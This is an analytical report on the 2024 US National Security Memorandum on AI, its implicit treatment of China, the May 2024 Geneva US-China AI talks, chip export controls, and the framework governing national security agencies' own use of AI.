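# The October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI and its treatment of China

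## Where the memorandum came from, and the Geneva talks that preceded it

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the first US national security strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), went to 26 senior officials, from the Vice President to the heads of the intelligence agencies. Its aims were to keep the United States ahead in developing safe AI, use AI for national security with suitable safeguards, and work with allies and partners on international rules. A classified annex covered more sensitive matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. With the memorandum, the White House published the "Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security" (the framework),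 a set of rules for agencies' own use of AI.

President Donald Trump replaced the October 2024 memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also withdrew the guidance that accompanied the earlier one.

The memorandum refers to "strategic competitors" without naming any rival country. But when Biden signed it in October 2024, his administration had already been restricting sales of advanced chips to China for two years. It had also sent a delegation to Geneva in May 2024 to talk with Chinese officials about the risks of AI.

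### An instruction to agencies

A national security memorandum is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Presidents have used such directives since the Second World War, and each administration tends to rename them. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama Presidential Policy Directives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019). Many stay secret for years or decades, so NSM-25 was unusual in being mostly public.

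Issuing the directive as a memorandum rather than an executive order made no legal difference. The Justice Department opinion *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* concludes that a directive has the same substantive legal effect as an executive order, and that both survive a change of administration until a president acts on them. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the memorandum, on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), but the memorandum itself formally stayed in force for another sixteen months.

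The memorandum bound nobody outside the government. Under section 8(c), it gave no one a right they could enforce in court against the United States or its officials. Someone harmed by an agency's AI system would have had to sue under another law. AI companies could decline safety testing through the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that dealt with developers, because it was voluntary. The testing concerned "frontier AI models", meaning general-purpose systems near the best performance of their time. Agencies had to carry out their tasks within existing law and with the money Congress had provided.

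The memorandum also had no authority over Chinese companies. Blocking chip sales to China required a Commerce Department regulation, and the department had been issuing those since 2022. The president could use the memorandum to tell US officials how to think about a competitor and what to prepare for, which is one reason its wording deserves attention.

### Section 4.8 and the gap in the civilian rules

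Biden asked for the memorandum in section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). He told his national security adviser and a deputy chief of staff to run a process across the agencies and bring him a proposed memorandum within 270 days, by late July 2024. He signed the memorandum about three months after that date, but the deadline applied only to the proposal.

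Section 4.8 required the memorandum to guide the military and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, with specific risk-management practices wherever AI use might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people. The memorandum also had to direct continued action against the use of AI by "adversaries and other foreign actors" in ways that threatened the United States or its allies. The assignment therefore included both rules for the US government's own conduct and measures against foreign rivals before any American official had agreed to hold AI talks with China.

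The order also left the memorandum to cover AI in national security systems. On 28 March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued Memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for how agencies manage the risks of the AI they use in ordinary government work. It did not apply to AI inside a national security system. The law firm Covington summarises the legal definition of such a system as any information system that involves intelligence work, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment integral to weapons; that serves a military or intelligence mission; or whose contents are classified in the interest of defence or foreign policy.

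Public commenters on OMB's draft disliked this exemption. Some thought the definition was so broad that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial security purpose, and they worried especially about law enforcement and immigration. Others raised concerns about systems that both civilian and intelligence agencies use. A few wanted no exemption for the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

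OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (M-24-10, 2024) kept the exclusion for national security systems and explained why. Section 10.1(i) of Biden's order excluded those systems from the civilian guidance and reserved them for the memorandum. Congress had also exempted the intelligence agencies from the Advancing American AI Act, one of the laws behind M-24-10, and the Defense Department from the act's requirement to list AI uses. OMB added that federal law limits the grounds on which an agency may call something a national security system, so agencies could not apply the label at will.

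This answer addresses legal authority, but not whether separate rules were a good idea. There is a practical case for them that OMB did not make. The civilian rules rely heavily on publication, including of agencies' compliance plans and a summary of every waiver they granted, and an agency that runs secret systems can't publish much of that.

In the memorandum, Biden described the framework as the national security counterpart to M-24-10, the civilian rules, and wanted it to be as consistent with those rules as possible. The framework applied to intelligence agencies at all times and to other agencies only when they used AI as part of a national security system. The Executive Office of the President was exempt. A single department could therefore follow the civilian rules for one AI system and the framework for another.

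### Chips and a summit

On 7 October 2022, before the Geneva talks and the memorandum, the Commerce Department applied new export controls, which are rules about what firms may sell abroad, to advanced computing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the controls were meant to limit China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military applications. A ban on finished chips alone would have left China free to buy chipmaking machines and produce its own.

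Chips were a natural target because the leading AI systems need enormous computing power. A year later, on 17 October 2023, the department tightened the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) again gave China's military modernisation as the reason.

Twenty-nine days later, Biden met President Xi Jinping at the Filoli estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. (Chinese statements call the meeting the San Francisco summit.) They agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. Biden presented this to reporters as the third of three steps forward, after cooperation against fentanyl and the return of direct contact between the two militaries. He said experts from both countries would discuss "risk and safety issues" while the United States would "continue to compete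 vigorously with the PRC" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference*, 2023).

The restrictions came up at the same meeting. Biden told Xi that he would keep taking the steps needed to stop advanced US technology from being used against US security, without unduly limiting trade, according to the White House's own summary, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives Xi's position at more length in *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). He complained of export controls, investment screening and sanctions, and called the stifling of China's technological progress "nothing but a move to contain China's high-quality development".

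The two governments also described the AI agreement differently. The Americans said the talks would cover safety and the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese ministry placed them under "dialogue and cooperation" and reported that Xi had named AI as one of the fields in which the two countries should work together. Cooperation on AI would go well beyond discussing its dangers, and American officials later took care to rule most of it out, though the Chinese wording can also be read as routine diplomatic phrasing. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called the agreement a "modest deliverable" and observed that neither the form nor the substance of the talks was clear.

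### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The Geneva talks took six months to arrange. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold them, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

On a press call before the talks, reported in Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), US officials said they wanted to exchange views on technical risks and let each side state its concerns directly. They sought no particular deliverable, ruled out joint research, and said "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". One official argued that the United States had long dealt with competitors on matters of global safety, and that communication about critical AI risks could make the world safer even when governments disagreed about much else.

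At that point, the administration reconciled its two policies by keeping them apart. It discussed AI risk with Beijing and left chips to the Commerce Department.

Beijing had never accepted that division, and its announcement of the meeting did not commit China to observing it. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the agenda as the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The White House announcement mentioned only the risks of advanced AI systems and how each government understood and addressed them.

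Tarun Chhabra, the White House senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Their delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator) and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

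Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry, although US officials had told reporters that military uses of AI would come up. Officials from the US Commerce Department, which writes the export controls, did attend.

The talks took place behind closed doors, so the evidence for what happened is what each government chose to publish. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive". It said the American delegates spoke of AI's benefits for development and the need for safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". It said they also wanted to keep lines of communication open as part of "responsibly managing competition". Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council spokesperson who issued the statement, did not elaborate on the misuse, according to the Associated Press report *In first AI dialogue, U.S.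 cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024). Before the meeting, a US official had told reporters that China was rapidly deploying AI across civilian and military sectors, often in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

The Chinese foreign ministry's readout, which the website Geopolitechs posted with an English translation, gives China's side of the exchange. Yang's delegation described China's approach as people-centred, asked for the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI, and expressed "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in the field. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the version on the Chinese government's site, uses the harsher English wording "restrictions and repression". In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), Manoj Harjani, a research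 fellow in Singapore, took the phrase as a clear reference to the Commerce Department's export controls and expected them to remain an issue in any later round.

The American summary leaves out China's complaint about restrictions, and the Chinese summary leaves out the American complaint about misuse. Together they show that the attempt to keep the policies apart failed that day. The Chinese delegation was not solely responsible, because the Americans had excluded their own conduct from the agenda while including China's. Meanwhile, Reuters was reporting that the administration planned to extend its restrictions from chips to the most advanced AI models. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, highlighted that report and quoted Chinese academics who argued that treating AI as a field of strategic competition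 was the obstacle to cooperation.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported a month later that the talks had produced no decisions, deliverables or joint statement. Neither side's readout gave a date for a second meeting. The common ground in the Chinese readout was limited to recognizing that AI brings both opportunities and risks and promising to carry out what the presidents had agreed at Woodside. The talks did not fail by the Americans' own standard, since they had asked for nothing more, but almost any meeting would have met that standard. RSIS's Harjani also thought the bar had been low, but he saw a useful precedent in officials meeting at all at a tense time.

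One concrete subject available for the Geneva talks was whether AI could decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration that only humans would make that decision. When reporters asked whether the delegation would give this priority in Geneva, a US official declined to prejudge the discussion, and nuclear weapons appear in neither readout. Harjani thought future talks should take up the question.

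## What the memorandum and its authors said about China

The public text of the memorandum never names China, but Biden wrote about rivals in several sections. In section 1(f), he warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" unless its agencies took up AI with "responsible speed". He wrote in section 3.1 that competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon put more into research than American developers could match without government help. Section 3.2 is about foreign states that want to obtain American AI and use it for their own security purposes. In section 3(a), he listed preventing "the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism" among the benefits of an American lead.

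Readers in Washington readily inferred that the memorandum was referring to China. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, describes China as by far the most formidable American competitor in AI. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Bill Drexel took the passage on espionage to be about the People's Republic of China (PRC) and wrote that Beijing had made exploiting American science a staple of its strategy.

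The memorandum's public text does not name China. The classified annex may be more explicit, but outsiders cannot check it. An official told reporters that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats". It also gave agencies tasks, on which section 6(b)(i) of the memorandum required them to report each year.

### The orders that served competition

Most of the memorandum's orders aimed at rivals came under the first of its three objectives, which was to lead the world in developing AI.

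Biden first declared it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the United States, and told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal authority to bring in experts on AI and chips. He also gave officials 90 days to begin work on faster visas for applicants in sensitive technologies, including ways to send fewer of them for extra security review. This was in tension with the memorandum's warnings about insider threats. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS asked whether the vetting would count an applicant's links to "foreign countries of concern", a question Biden had left to the agencies. Her colleague Paul Scharre thought the benefit was worth pursuing, because attracting foreign talent is an advantage the United States has over China.

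The memorandum also required defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned computing facilities, and the White House chief of staff's office to speed up permits for data centres and the power plants that supply them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS compared that with total US generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts, and noted that Congress and the states held much of the authority the White House would need.

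Other orders protected what American companies had already built:

- National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help it detect foreign threats to the AI industry.
- Within 180 days, intelligence officials had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the likeliest ways a foreign actor could disrupt them.
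- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American firms, had to consider whether a deal would expose AI training techniques or a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned.

As part of its second objective, using AI for national security, the memorandum gave the Defense Department 150 days to study whether it could develop and share AI systems with selected allies. Biden's stated reason was that the American network of allies "confers significant advantages over competitors".

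The safety-testing order is harder to classify because Biden presented testing both as protection against accidents and misuse and as a way to preserve American leadership. The AI Safety Institute had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier AI models before their release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models with such abilities. Biden also told agencies planning classified tests of AI models for chemical and biological threats to make sure nobody mistook the tests for work on offensive weapons. Caleb Withers of CNAS took this to be a concern about other countries. If he is right, the instruction is a rare acknowledgement in the memorandum that a rival might misread something the United States did for its own safety.

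The public text contains no order on export controls. When a reporter asked about them, an official said only that the memorandum stressed, "at a high level", the importance of maintaining those policies and keeping up with efforts to evade them.

Every deadline mentioned above fell after Biden left office on 20 January 2025, the earliest by two days. He signed the memorandum twelve days before the election, so the orders depended on a successor who had not yet been elected.

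### Section 5(c)(i)

Section 5(c)(i) is the only provision in the public text that addresses future diplomacy with rivals. It gave the State Department 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. The strategy had to cover relations with allies and work in bodies such as the United Nations and the G7, and to include "guidance on engaging with competitors".

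Biden did not specify which competitors he meant by that phrase, what American diplomats should discuss with them, or through what channel. "Engaging" could mean anything from a dialogue on accidents to arguing against Chinese proposals at the United Nations. He also did not order a second round of the Geneva talks.

The rest of the instruction leaned towards spreading American norms. Biden wanted the strategy to follow as closely as possible his executive order and a list of international texts, including a G7 code of conduct and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies. China belongs to neither body. But the list also included the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AI, which China had co-sponsored, so the State Department had at least one text in common with China to start from.

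It would be unfair to expect a negotiating plan from a presidential memorandum, and the order did keep the department from writing a strategy only for allies. Drexel welcomed this because he considered what to do about China "one of the trickier issues" in AI diplomacy. He added that discussions with Beijing had so far led to no tangible action.

### What officials said aloud

Officials named China more freely when they spoke. On 23 October 2024, the day before publication, two unnamed senior officials briefed reporters by telephone. One warned of "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China" if agencies failed to adopt AI, according to the White House transcript. The same official called faster adoption "particularly imperative" because countries like China saw similar opportunities to modernise their own militaries and intelligence services. The other said that the United States had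 to "out-compete our adversaries". Neither mentioned the Geneva talks, even when they answered a question about autonomous weapons by describing American diplomacy on military AI.

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), released with the memorandum, names the PRC once, as a co-sponsor of the UN resolution. Its complaint about espionage refers only to unnamed "competitors".

The fact sheet also claims more than the public text supports. It describes the memorandum as making the collection of intelligence on rivals' operations against American AI "a top-tier intelligence priority", and Sullivan said much the same. The public text orders only a review of intelligence priorities, followed by recommendations. The annex may contain the stronger instruction, or the fact sheet may describe the result that officials expected from the review.

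Sullivan presented the memorandum to rising military and civilian officials at the National Defense University in Washington on 24 October. His account was the only one of the four to mention Geneva.

| Account | Was China named? | In what connection? | Geneva talks mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum (public text) | No | None | No |
| White House fact sheet | Once | Co-sponsor of the UN resolution | No |
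| White House press call | Twice, by officials | Strategic surprise; military and intelligence modernisation | No |
| Sullivan's speech | Repeatedly | Huawei, science spending, the UN resolution, repression, digital infrastructure abroad | Yes |

### Sullivan's case for doing both

Sullivan began from the premise that the United States was in "an age of strategic competition in an interdependent world", in which it had to compete hard and also work with others on problems too large for any one country.

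Sullivan described a limited purpose for dialogue with China. He said that the United States should "always be willing" to talk with the PRC about AI "to better understand risks and counter misperceptions", and he called the Geneva meeting an "initial conversation" between experts. He did not suggest that talks would improve relations generally or lead either country to slow its development of AI.

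He added that the meetings did "not diminish our deep concerns" about how the PRC used AI to repress its own people, spread misinformation and undermine the security of the United States and its allies.

He then said that developing countries wanted AI and did not want to be left behind. He said the digital infrastructure China was building would not protect their data, could enable surveillance and censorship, and could leave them open to coercion. The United States therefore had to "provide a more attractive path" before they committed to Chinese systems, while still guarding its most advanced technology. He previewed a new policy on chip exports that was meant to serve both purposes.

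These positions are compatible. Two governments can compete over a technology and still warn each other about its dangers, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons. Sullivan's argument also answers the common complaint that such talks reward bad conduct. If the purpose is to learn what the other side fears and how it might misread you, you have more reason to talk to a rival than to a friend.

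The speech contains no rule for cases where the two aims conflict. Sullivan said American agencies had to deploy AI faster than rivals who were in "a persistent quest to leapfrog" them. Chinese officials could make the same argument to their own officers, which would give each side a reason to accept more risk. A serious dialogue would have to address that pressure. Sullivan did argue that safety rules help agencies move faster, but he was talking about American adoption of AI, so his argument is no reassurance about what a hurried competitor might do.

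The word "misperceptions" also understates the dispute. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had correctly understood the American technology restrictions it objected to. The United States did intend to keep the best chips out of China. More talks could correct mistaken beliefs about the policy's purpose or reach, but they could not remove a disagreement about the policy itself.

### The later accounts

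Sullivan faced a version of this objection in 2025, after leaving office, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. The host, Nathan Labenz, compared the chip controls to the American oil embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor and asked whether Chinese leaders might be right to think that the United States was holding them down. Sullivan replied that the controls covered only the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, and that he had seen no sign that China thought it must go to war over them. He also saw a tension in critics' argument that the controls are both provocative and useless.

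Labenz pressed Sullivan on civilian uses, such as AI doctors. Sullivan accepted that the problem was "a real one", because the same chips serve medicine and weapons. But he said that Chinese technology firms had such close ties to the military that nobody could enforce a rule allowing only civilian use. This is a reasonable defence of the controls and a strong reply to the charge that they invite war. It is much weaker evidence that talks on AI risk can make progress while the controls stay in place.

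He called the wider approach "managed competition", in which the two countries would "compete like hell" with enough diplomacy to keep the rivalry from becoming a conflict. He compared talks on AI risk to arms control with the Soviet Union, when both sides built weapons while negotiating about them. He was sceptical of any grand bargain because he regarded competition as a "chronic condition" of the relationship.

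Labenz doubted that the comparison held. Satellites can see missile silos, but it is much harder to know what happens inside a data centre, and he asked whether both countries would have to give up seeking strategic dominance. Sullivan said that his answer would sound "a little bit evasive", because all good diplomacy is. He said that nobody yet knew what powerful AI would look like, and he preferred some ambiguity to a firm declaration either way. He still wanted the United States to stay in the lead, to make sure that no other country got so far ahead that Americans were defenceless, and to keep lines of communication open. China could adopt the last two aims as its own, but the two countries cannot both lead. Ambiguity might let officials put off that problem for some years, which may be all Sullivan intended.

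Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, put much less weight on dialogue. At an event on 9 December 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he listed the administration's AI priorities, which included using the technology in "our competition, especially with China" and "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own". The second aim goes further than keeping a lead, although he was giving an unscripted answer to a question.

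Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan, asked how the United States should engage allies, unaligned countries and "our competitors and potential adversaries". Buchanan discussed the G7 code, the declaration on military AI and the UN resolution, noting that China was among the resolution's 123 co-sponsors. He did not mention the Geneva talks with Beijing on AI risk. The omission is only suggestive, because he was trying to persuade the incoming Trump administration to keep Biden's policies, and its officials were unlikely to welcome such talks.

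### How outsiders read it

American analysts agreed that China mattered to the memorandum but disagreed about how much. CSIS concluded that most of the document explains how the United States intends to outcompete China. The Middle East Institute likewise saw it as a foundation for meeting the challenge from China. Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it was largely about the government's own use of AI, with the rivalry with China as "a backdrop". Dohmen's description fits the text better, because safety testing and the government's own adoption and oversight of AI take up more than half of it. CSIS could fairly answer that Biden meant to compete by adopting AI faster.

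CSIS also thought some provisions might complement diplomacy with China. Its example was the framework's ban on removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons, which it thought the two delegations had probably discussed in Geneva. Neither government's account of the talks confirms that. Owen Daniels of CSET similarly thought the memorandum could signal to competitors that the United States would develop military AI responsibly. He left open whether they would believe the signal or accept similar limits.

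Daniel Castro was more dismissive in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, judging the section on international governance the weakest part of the memorandum. He wrote that it "rings hollow", since American proclamations were unlikely to sway China, which was already winning over developing countries with investment. However, Section 5(c)(i) did not depend on converting China to democratic values, and the UN resolution shows that Beijing would sometimes sign an American text, though that resolution was not binding. Castro's complaint that the section lacked tactics is fair, because Biden had left them for the State Department to write after he left office.

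A different objection concerns Sullivan's plan to win over other countries. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS reported that American chip controls had made several governments worry that Washington would decide alone who could have advanced AI, so some were trying to reduce their dependence on American technology. Sullivan replied in the 2025 interview that most governments are "unsentimental" and will buy the better product. He admitted that if Chinese systems were about as good, buyers would prefer the cheaper and more open ones. His plan for competing abroad therefore depended on keeping a clear technical lead, which made the controls harder to give up in negotiations.

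China's government seems to have made no public statement about the memorandum. The closest thing to a response was a Global Times article published a day after the memorandum, *Biden's memorandum on AI to disrupt cooperation, warn experts* (2024). The memorandum does not name China, but the article quoted American news outlets that did. Li Baiyang, who teaches intelligence studies at Nanjing University, told the newspaper that the United States was building barriers to protect its dominance. He expected the spread of national security concerns into industry to interfere with international cooperation, including with China.

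A state newspaper chooses which experts to quote, so the article is poor evidence of what Chinese scholars thought in general. But Li's worry has some basis in the memorandum, because Section 3.2 lists "research collaborations" first among the methods that competitors had used to collect American science. Macao News' *Washington's national security memo on AI could intensify the tech war* (2024) relayed a South China Morning Post report in which analysts expected Beijing to invest more in AI and pursue self-reliance more urgently.

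An unnamed security expert in Beijing told Global Times that the United States was already using AI to collect intelligence and was writing rules for itself so that it could "point fingers at others". Some American critics also doubted those rules. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Atlantic Council commentary with contributions from ten specialists, reports concern in its summary that some of the prohibitions were too narrow. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, quoted Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union, who saw too little transparency and no independent oversight. Sullivan had contrasted American AI with a Chinese system built for surveillance and censorship, and the strength of that contrast depended on what the framework stopped American agencies from doing.

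## What the framework allowed and forbade agencies to do with AI

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* had four parts: restrictions on use, minimum safeguards for risky uses, inventories and monitoring, and training and accountability. It covered AI in national security systems, including AI that an agency already owned or bought from a company. It applied only to a system's AI functions, so an agency that added a language model to an old database did not have to review the whole database. The framework exempted basic research, controlled testing and trials of a product before purchase.

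The National Security Council's deputies committee, made up of second-ranking officials, could amend the framework without a new presidential memorandum, including by loosening its prohibitions. In Just Security's collection of expert reactions, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in Biden's White House, liked this arrangement because the rules could keep up with the technology.

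### Nine prohibited uses

The framework barred covered agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing any of nine things. Several of these bans had conditions that left agencies considerable latitude.

| Agencies could not use AI to | Exception or condition |
|---|---|
| Remove a human from critical steps in the President's nuclear decisions | None |
| Make the final decision on a person's immigration status, asylum or entry | None |
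| Infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics or similar traits from biometric data | Banned only if the agency relied solely on biometrics |
| Profile, target or track people for exercising their legal rights | Banned only if that was the sole basis |
| Suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer | Banned only if unlawful |
| Disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits | Banned only if unlawful |
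| Infer a person's emotional state | Allowed for a lawful and justified reason, such as the health of consenting staff |
| Estimate civilian casualties and damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and trained human oversight |
| Circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Allowed with a sufficient warning to readers |

The framework allowed officers planning an air strike to use AI to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill, or to judge whether any were present. The agency first had to test the system for that specific use and keep testing it throughout its life, and the trained staff responsible for the estimate had to oversee it. The framework gave no figure for how accurate the estimates had to be.

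The bans on "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people added little to existing law. The words "intent or purpose" narrowed the whole list further. If an agency used AI to find smugglers and the system flagged one ethnic group far more often than others without the agency intending it, the agency had not broken the ban on discrimination. It would have had to address the bias under the safeguards for high-impact uses, if those applied.

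The framework banned targeting people "solely" for their speech. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected to the word "solely". They told Just Security that agencies can usually point to some other factor, and Toomey said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long done so.

The nuclear ban was stricter. Agencies could not use AI to replace the human "in the loop" at any step that was critical to advising a president on whether to start or stop using nuclear weapons, or to carrying out that decision. Because the ban covered informing decisions as well as executing them, it also applied to the warnings and advice a president receives before ordering a launch. AI could still help with that work, for example by sorting missile-warning data, provided a person stayed involved in each critical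 step. The framework did not define "in the loop", so an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's conclusion might have qualified.

### High-impact uses, and one example

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. The framework also listed activities that counted as high-impact by default, such as identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action. Another was operating malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk the software spreading on its own. Agencies were allowed to operate such software if they applied the safeguards.

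Suppose an intelligence agency wanted AI to rank people by how likely they were to be terrorists, to help analysts decide whom to put on a watchlist. Classifying someone as a suspected terrorist was on the default list if it could affect that person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or rights. From 22 April 2025, 180 days after the framework came out, the agency had to apply the safeguards before using the system.

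An agency had to start with a written assessment of the AI system's purpose, benefits and possible failures, including evidence that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to examine the quality of the data. If a company had built the model and would not share its training data, the agency needed the company to describe the data adequately. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system.

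The next step was to test the model in a realistic context, which matters a great deal when the model is looking for terrorists, because they are rare. Suppose one person in 100,000 is a real threat, and the model catches 99% of real threats but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million people, it would flag about ten terrorists and about 10,000 innocent people. In a test on equal numbers of terrorists and innocent people, the same model would look 99% accurate. The framework set no limit on false alarms, so the agency itself would have decided whether that ratio was tolerable.

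Someone outside the development team then had to evaluate the system, "to the extent practicable", and give the results to the agency's AI governance board. That reviewer could be the agency's own chief AI officer. The agency also had to check for large differences in accuracy between demographic groups, train its analysts in how the model fails, and guard against their trusting it too much. Once the system was running, the agency had to keep monitoring it, hold periodic human reviews, and make someone clearly accountable for decisions based on its output.

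The chief AI officer could waive any of these steps, such as the bias check, for up to a year, and could then renew the waiver. The officer first had to find in writing that the step would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer also had to consult civil liberties staff or other relevant officials, but did not need their consent. The department head and the president's national security adviser had to be told of the waiver within three days. As Liang noted, officers could waive only safeguards, not prohibitions.

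An innocent person on the resulting watchlist had no right to know that AI had played a part. But if AI contributed to a decision to deny a federal employee a job or access to classified information, the agency had to tell the employee, where law and policy allowed, and offer a human review where practicable.

### Weapons

The framework left AI in autonomous weapons to a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. The version of the directive in force in 2024, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban these weapons.

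Three senior officials had to approve most such weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three had to approve them before the military fielded them. Some systems were exempt from this review, including human-supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship. The Pentagon had copied the phrase about human judgment from its earlier directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in that directive.

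The directive applied only to the Defense Department. It did not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in armed drone operations, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. The framework's single sentence on the subject may have closed that gap by requiring every agency to follow the directive's policies, but it gave the CIA no review process of its own.

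### Who checked the agencies

Each covered agency had to have a chief AI officer and a governance board within 60 days of the framework's release, while Biden was still in office. Agencies also had to send the national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses, train their staff, record who was accountable for each system and update their protections for whistleblowers. Departments had to publish how many waivers they had granted and how many were still active.

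Sullivan said that he and Biden had gone back and forth for two or three months, and that Biden had asked how they could be confident of enforcement "through crisis and contingency", according to Breaking Defense's *Clear guardrails mean faster progress on AI* (2024). The framework relied mostly on officials inside each agency for enforcement, which drew the heaviest criticism. The ACLU said agencies would "police themselves", according to SecurityWeek's *New Rules for US National Security Agencies Balance AI's Promise*. *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024), from the privacy group EPIC, found no clear requirement for independent oversight and little detail on what agencies would have to publish.

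Patel warned in Just Security that internal checks might fail. She said that oversight offices at Homeland Security had consistently failed to stop racial and religious profiling because they lacked authority and support from their leaders. Outsiders also could not tell which programmes came under the framework and which under the civilian rules. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, called AI inside secret agencies a "double black box" and noted that the memorandum required no reports to Congress. The framework went slightly further, requiring civil liberties officers to describe every waiver in the reports they make to congressional committees under a 2007 law. Patel called this requirement potentially important but was waiting to see how much the reports would reveal, because earlier ones had often contained little detail.

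Nor could an outsider force the issue in court, because the framework, like the memorandum, created no enforceable rights.

The safeguards had some substance. In a public letter posted by the Brennan Center (2024) in July 2024, civil society groups had asked for the civilian rules to serve as the baseline, and they largely got that. Patel thought the safeguards resembled the civilian ones and welcomed the added requirement to check data quality. Venkatasubramanian was sceptical that security agencies would use AI responsibly, but said the documents went well beyond what the law required. An agency that followed the rules in good faith would have caught many bad systems, though critics objected that nobody outside could tell whether it had.

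### Do clear rules speed adoption?

Officials argued that the restrictions would help agencies adopt AI faster. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said that "uncertainty breeds caution" and compared the framework to early railway safety standards, which he said had let trains run faster. On the press call, an official said that agencies experimented less when they did not know what the law and policy allowed. CSIS suggested that a list of what is forbidden and a procedure for the rest should also reassure officials in large bureaucracies, who fear for their careers if they break a rule they have never heard of.

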